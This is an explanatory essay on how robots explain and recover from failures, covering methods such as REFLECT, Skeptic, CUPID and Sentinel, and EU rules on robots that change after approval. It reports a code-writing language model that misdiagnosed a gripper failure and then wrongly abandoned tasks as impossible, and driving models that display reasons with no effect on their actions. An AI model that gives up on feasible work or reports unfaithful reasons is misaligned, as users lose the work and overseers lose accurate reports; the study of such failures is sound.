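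| Method | Execution: explained | Execution: repaired | Planning: explained | Planning: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 41.9 | – | 56.1 |
| Whole log in one question | 46.5 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 64.9 |
| Log of each step's end only | 76.7 | 51.2 | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Full method | 88.4 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 80.7 |

These percentages correspond to 80 repairs with the full method and 50 without an explanation. The planner without an explanation still received the original plan, the final state of the room and the goal. But when a cup was blocking a coffee machine, it repeated the original plan, while the planner with an explanation moved the cup first.

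The simulator identified every object correctly, which a real robot can't do. In tests on 30 failures of a real robot arm, GPT-4 correctly explained 69 per cent of execution failures and 79 per cent of planning failures. Liu and colleagues didn't test repairs on the real arm.

### Newer systems that check and correct

More recent systems look for problems before or during an action. *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) uses a language model to work out what must be true before the robot can carry out an instruction, then call other software to check each condition. If two objects match the instruction, or something prevents the action, the model outputs an explanation of the problem, and a language model plans a recovery that may include asking a person. In a simulated home, these explanations made recovery more successful.

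*FailSafe* (2025) adds a vision-language model that takes control of a robot arm every ten steps, checks for a failure and outputs a corrective movement if it finds one. On three simulated tasks, it increased the success rates of two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0-FAST, by 8.0 and 4.0 per cent. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) also improved success in simulation and on a real robot, using a model trained to reason about failures.

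The reported gains come from adding a whole assistant, so they don't show how much the explanation contributed. REFLECT's comparison is more informative because it removed only the explanation. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) separates the stages differently, with a benchmark that independently scores how well a model detects a failure, diagnoses it and plans a recovery. These scores could identify a model that diagnoses a failure correctly but plans the wrong recovery.

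### When a wrong explanation is worse than none

Even unreliable explanations helped in the REFLECT tests. When GPT-4 received the whole log in a single prompt, it correctly explained fewer than half of the execution failures. It still repaired 60.5 per cent of them, compared with 41.9 per cent without an explanation.

A wrong explanation costs little if the helper can quickly try something else. Imagine that a fault has six equally likely causes and each remedy takes a minute to try. Without an explanation, the helper needs 3.5 attempts on average. If the explanation is wrong, the helper wastes one attempt and then needs three more on average to find the right remedy among the other five. With an explanation that is right 82 per cent of the time, the average is

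0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.54 attempts

The explanation would save time if it were right more than one time in six, the rate expected from guessing. But this assumes that the helper keeps trying and that a wrong remedy does no damage. The second assumption was false for the Cruise car, whose wrong diagnosis of a side impact made it move with a person underneath.

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, studied what happens when the first condition fails. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that writes programs for a robot, runs them and revises those that fail. In one task, the gripper missed a drawer handle and closed on nothing. The control software reported only that the gripper had closed, and the model concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked. For that reason, it then gave up on a second task with the same drawer.

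Sun and colleagues gave the model a log of physical measurements, such as how far the jaws closed and whether the depth camera detected anything between them. The log labeled each diagnosis as an inference, so the model could check it against the measurements. The researchers also made it harder for the model to save lessons for later tasks. A lesson now had to come from a program that worked in at least eight of 15 trials, and another copy of the model still had to reproduce the repair.

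With both changes, the model wrongly judged an average of 8.5 out of 60 tasks impossible, down from 19.5. Success across a set of 80 tasks rose from 63.4 to 78.3 per cent. These averages come from only two complete runs of each method, but on the 60 tasks both runs with the changes did better than both runs without them. Sun and colleagues made the changes together, so the log may not account for the whole improvement.

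Deleting the false conclusions rarely helped the model succeed. On seven tasks where it had always failed, Sun and colleagues removed or rewrote its claims of impossibility and required it to try three different strategies. It succeeded in nine of 350 attempts, because it kept trying small variations of its original approach and explaining the failures in the same way. With strategies from a stronger model, it succeeded in 342. The model could use a good strategy but rarely found one while it misunderstood the failure.

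These experiments show that better-grounded diagnoses lead to better repairs. They don't directly test whether a false diagnosis is worse than none, because the model always made some diagnosis. But the drawer case makes it likely that a false diagnosis is worse when it ends the search, since without a theory about the drawer, the model would have had no reason to abandon the second task.

An explanation can also match the robot's internal record and still misdiagnose the failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a language model that writes explanations from features inside a robot's policy. For π0.5 in simulation, 75 per cent of the model's answers matched the record, but it identified the simulator's failure type only 33 per cent of the time. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well, at 36 per cent. In a test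 with cups on a real robot, the model identified the right failure in four of ten cases. It classified only one or two of eight successful attempts as normal, so a helper who trusted it would often look for faults that didn't exist.

### Tracing failures to the training data

Repairing one failed attempt usually leaves the policy unchanged, so the robot may fail in the same way again. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford thesis, presents CUPID, a method engineers can use to find which training examples led to the failures. It works on policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations.

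The most direct test would be to remove each demonstration in turn, retrain the policy and count its failures, but that would take far too long. CUPID instead uses the network's gradients to estimate how the policy would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. It then gives each demonstration the score

average of R × I over a set of test runs

where R is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and I measures how much the demonstration increased the likelihood of the actions the robot took in that run. Engineers can remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add new ones with high scores, and retrain.

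In one of Agia's experiments, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed a person sliding the bin, and the rest showed a person lifting it into place. Agia then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot could not see this change. It always slid the bin and failed every time.

In an example with invented numbers, a sliding demonstration with an average I of 0.6 in these failed runs scores −0.6. A lifting demonstration that made the same actions less likely, with an average I of −0.2, scores 0.2. CUPID would therefore remove the sliding demonstration first, even though the robot has never succeeded. After retraining on the selected data, the robot succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials.

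In another experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In training, horizontal pulls had usually appeared with a white background, so when the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even if there was a book on top, which then fell. CUPID identified the demonstrations that had led to this shortcut, and retraining raised the success rate from 44 to 84 per cent. A rival method, Demo-SCORE, compares successful and failed runs. It appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the background. On a third task, tying a knot in a rope, CUPID improved success by 38 per cent on average.

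Retraining also tests whether CUPID's explanation is faithful, and removing the demonstrations it linked to the failure did change how the robot handled the bin. But each success rate comes from only 25 trials, and the trials repeated the kind of situation that had exposed the fault. They show that engineers can repair a known weakness, but not whether the robot will cope better with unfamiliar situations. For example, a robot that has learned mainly to lift bins may do worse with one that is too heavy to lift.

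Removing data doesn't always help, either. In a simulated task called Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse. CUPID's calculations also take about as much computation as training the policy, so this kind of adaptation is too slow to help a robot that is failing now.

### When nobody has time to read

Someone or something must notice that a robot is failing before it can be rescued. Agia's monitoring system, Sentinel, splits failure detection between a fast statistical check and a slower vision-language model.

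The fast check, STAC, compares consecutive plans, which overlap because these policies plan several movements ahead and replan before finishing them. A robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but if it keeps switching between the two, it will probably fail. Each time the robot replans, STAC samples many possible plans, measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous round, and adds that change to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit that 95 per cent of earlier successful runs stayed below.

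A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC detected only 44 per cent of failures. The vision-language model is used to detect them by assessing from video whether the robot is making progress. With both monitors, Sentinel detected 93 per cent.

Sentinel also did well on a real robot that pushed a chair, detecting all ten failures and raising one false alarm in ten successful runs. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit someone. STAC is much faster, but its alarm doesn't explain what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* gives an example in which even the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began.

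Robots can recover without an explanation. *RESETTLE* (2026) starts a correction whenever the policy's proposed actions disagree with each other. Like STAC, it misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. In one test, a robot put butter outside the basket without triggering a correction. Even when a correction begins, it may not address the mistake. One robot went towards a wine bottle when it should have opened a drawer, and the recovery didn't return it to the task.

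A system that can predict a failure can give people more time by explaining the problem in advance, which LeMasurier (2024) calls a proactive approach. Alternatively, the robot can act first and explain afterwards. In an online study, *REX* (2024) found that people trusted a robot more, and were more satisfied with it, when it repaired a problem and explained what it had done than when it did nothing. Because the comparison robot did neither, much of the benefit may have come from the repair itself.

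Explanations make these robots more adaptable mainly by bringing in a person or planner who can do what the policy can't. The porter can dry the wheels, GPT-4 can plan to move the cup, and an engineer can change the training data. A correct diagnosis won't get the robot moving if no one is free to read it, as happened when hundreds of robotaxis requested help at once. Like those cars, a hospital robot needs a safe default, such as stopping clear of the beds. It can then display the fault for the porter and save its sensor record for the engineers.

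## What regulators require when a robot changes after approval

Engineers who trace a robot's failures to its training data will usually want to retrain it. If the robot is already in use, the law may require them to have the new version assessed first. Two European Union (EU) laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, directly address machines that change after they go on sale. Both require robots to be understandable to the people who work with them, but neither requires a policy that a person can read. Both also allow for changes that the robot's maker planned in advance.

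### Which law covers which robot

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Software in a surgical robot normally counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger someone and the robot needs an independent safety assessment. The category would include a program that decides where to cut, but not one that only schedules cleaning.

These duties were due to start earlier, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct control, so factory arms and hospital delivery robots will instead come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation.

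| Robot | Main EU rules | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | AI Act, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 for the AI Act's high-risk duties |
| Delivery robot or factory arm | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft or drone | Aviation law, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | When the European Commission adopts new aviation rules |

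The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, which have their own approval rules, and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to cars directly either.

As of October 2026, therefore, makers of surgical and delivery robots do not yet have to meet any of the duties described below. The AI Act already requires organisations that make or use AI to help their staff understand it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

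### Understandable output from an unreadable policy

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Their instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

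These requirements all concern the output, which for a surgical robot might be an instruction such as "clip the duct" and the movement that follows. The maker could probably comply while using a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as the hospital's staff know what the instruction means and when not to rely on it.

The Act's recitals, or introductory notes, go a little further. According to *Recital 72* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), users should be able to understand how a system works. But recitals help interpret the law and don't create duties of their own. A surgeon can also understand broadly how a robot works without being able to follow each decision.

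A maker could also use post-hoc explanations. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to several clauses of Article 13. None of those clauses requires an explanation to be faithful. The instructions for use must be correct, but a robot with correct instructions could still display reasons that have no effect on its movements, as some driving models do.

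A hospital misled by such a display would have a better argument under the Act's human oversight rule. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires the people who oversee a system to be able to interpret its output "correctly". A surgeon can't do that if the display reads "slowing because of bleeding" when the robot actually slowed because of a reflection. Nobody can know whether authorities will accept this argument, because the duty does not apply yet.

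### Awareness of over-reliance

Article 14 also requires that a system's overseers be able to monitor it, overrule it and stop it in a safe state. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) equates automation bias with overtrust.

Making surgeons aware of overtrust does not ensure that they avoid it. They could remember a manual's warning about automation bias and still follow a wrong instruction from the robot. In the staged fire described earlier, people followed a robot they had seen fail minutes before. A stricter test of compliance would count how often surgeons follow the robot's correct instructions and overrule its wrong ones, using measurements like those made with the simulated scout robot.

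Such a test would also need to be repeated after updates. Suppose surgeons have learned to check the clips while the robot pauses before cutting. If an update shortens that pause from four seconds to one, they will still expect the longer pause and may object too late. Article 13 requires the maker's instructions to list any changes planned at the time of the first assessment. It does not itself require that surgeons be notified on the day a change takes effect, which is when they need to know.

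### "What it is going to do and why"

The Machinery Regulation requires reasons more directly. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why". Operators include anyone who moves, cleans or repairs the machine, so the term would cover a porter who pushes a stopped delivery robot out of a corridor.

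But this rule may not give the porter all the information he needs. It concerns planned actions, so a display reading "waiting for assistance" might comply without telling him that the wheels slipped. The rule is also one of the regulation's ergonomic principles, which aim to reduce operators' discomfort and stress, and it requires the reason to be comprehensible but not necessarily faithful.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. The term clearly covers a robot that retrains itself every night. It is less clear whether it covers a robot whose neural network engineers trained before sale and then froze, although the porter would need an explanation of that robot's decisions just as much.

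### Records for the authorities

The European Union's machinery rules also require a self-evolving machine to be able to record data on its safety-related decisions if software performs a safety function in it. These data must be kept for one year. For all safety software, a log of the versions uploaded after sale must be kept for five years.

If a delivery robot injured someone and an authority began investigating 18 months later, the authority could therefore find out which version had been running, but the record of the robot's decision might be gone. The maker may keep that record for longer, but this rule would not require it.

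The records exist only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the law. The rule does not give the porter or the hospital access to them, and an authority must first know there is something to request. That was a serious obstacle after the Cruise crash, when some officials did not know the car had moved again.

This duty doesn't require a readable policy, because a neural network's inputs, outputs and internal numbers are all data on its decisions.

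### How far a machine may adjust itself

The Machinery Regulation limits adaptation more directly than it requires explanation. Neither a machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

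These limits leave room for online adaptation. Suppose a delivery robot continually estimates the friction between its wheels and the floor. Its stopping distance is

v²/(2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs about 0.23 metres to stop if μ is 0.5, as on a dry floor, and 1.15 metres if μ is 0.1, as on a very wet one.

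If the robot lowers its estimate of the floor's grip after a skid, it will brake earlier, which is unlikely to injure anyone. Raising the estimate is more dangerous, because a robot that treats a wet floor as dry will begin braking almost a metre too late. The maker could therefore let the robot lower the estimate freely but raise it only after a test stop from 0.3 metres per second, which takes less than 5 centimetres even on the wet floor. An assessor could check this limit without understanding how the robot calculates its estimate.

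The restriction on movement space could interfere more with recovery. A robot whose defined space is one corridor couldn't leave it to make way for a fire crew, even if the lobby next door was empty. The maker could give the robot more freedom to adapt by defining the space as the whole ground floor, but would first have to assess the risks of it meeting visitors, wheelchairs and revolving doors.

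### Changes planned in advance

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, after any "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. But a system that keeps learning in use doesn't need one for changes that its maker determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* says that changes such as a new operating system, software architecture or purpose can require a new assessment. Under the recital, learning that automatically adapts how the system carries out its functions is exempt if the first assessment covered those changes. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 43, but the article will have little effect until the high-risk requirements start to apply.

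Suppose a gallbladder robot like SRT-H, which chooses among 18 corrective movements, learns each night from the corrections that surgeons spoke during the day. The maker's plan, which is invented here, might contain these limits:

- **What may change:** Only the choice of corrective movement. The order of the steps, the cutting motion and the speed limits stay fixed.
- **How the maker tests it:** Each new version must choose the right correction in at least 700 of 1,000 recorded scenes, and must never start a cut before the clips are in place.
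- **What happens after a failure:** The robot keeps using the previous version.

A version that scores 760 with no early cuts could operate the next morning, but one that scores 820 and cuts early in a single scene could not, although it is better on average. If the hospital then wanted the robot to press on a bleeding vessel, the maker would have to add a nineteenth movement, which is outside the plan and so would probably need a new assessment.

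Article 43 doesn't prescribe this format. Nobody has to interpret the network to apply the plan. The assessor examines the limits and the tests, so the details of the tests are very important. For example, if each version only had to score within 10 scenes of the previous one, 12 updates could lower the score from 700 to 580 without breaking the rule. The plan therefore needs a fixed minimum score.

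Frequent updates also make it more likely that a flawed version will pass testing. If each night's version cuts early in 3 scenes out of 1,000 on average, and the maker tests it on 1,000 new scenes, it has a 5 per cent chance of showing no early cut (0.997 to the power of 1,000). Over 30 nights, the chance that at least one flawed version passes is about 78 per cent. The maker could reduce this risk by testing on more scenes or updating less often.

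The Machinery Regulation also exempts planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification. A change meets the definition only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. This definition suits changes like fitting a larger blade to a saw. But an unplanned software update could make a delivery robot more likely to hit people without requiring a new guard. The update might then not count as a substantial modification, although the regulation's other safety duties would still apply.

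If a hospital's own engineers substantially modify the surgical robot by retraining it, they become its provider under the AI Act and take on the maker's duties. The European Union's Omnibus requires the original maker to tell new providers about known limitations and failure modes, and to give them technical access for testing. This kind of explanation helps engineers adapt the robot. If they know that it confuses the two tubes in swollen tissue, they can test for that before they change anything else.

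### Do the rules favour frozen robots?

A maker can avoid all this work by never changing the robot, and the Omnibus makes this especially attractive for older models. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

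Suppose the maker sells the first unit in July 2028 and learns two years later that the robot misidentifies tubes in swollen tissue. If the repair requires a significant change to the design, the improved robot must meet all the high-risk requirements, which did not apply to the faulty one. Medical-device law still applies and may force the maker to act, but the AI Act makes repairing the robot more expensive than leaving it unchanged. A plan for change may not help, because Article 43 relies on a plan from the first assessment, and the old model was never assessed under the Act.

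The Machinery Regulation also sets tougher approval procedures for machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions, placing them in the same group as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Ordinary logic units for safety functions are in the less strict group, so a manufacturer who could use either has a reason to choose the logic unit, which does not learn.

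For new robots, planned changes answer part of this objection well. The surgical robot in the example could improve every night with a network that nobody can interpret, and the delivery robot could adjust its braking many times a second. The law limits how far such robots may change and sets how well they must perform afterwards. It doesn't require simpler policies, so it doesn't impose the usual form of the trade-off between interpretability and adaptability.

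A maker could still have more freedom to change a readable policy, because the changes are easier to check. A few tests may be enough to justify letting a slip threshold vary between 2 and 5 per cent. A similar adjustment to a neural network might need thousands of tests, so the maker might settle for a narrower range. The duties have not yet started, so there are no approved plans to compare.

Planning works less well for situations nobody foresaw. The Omnibus gives makers more chances to discover them by letting them test AI in medical devices and some other regulated products under real conditions before approval, with safeguards. A surgical robot might encounter swollen tissue or an unfamiliar endoscope in such a trial, and the maker could then include them in its plan. It probably wouldn't encounter something that happens once in 10,000 operations. For those cases, the law relies on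 a person who can stop the robot and on the robot having a safe way to stop. If a clip is half closed on an artery, stopping safely may mean holding still until the surgeon takes over.
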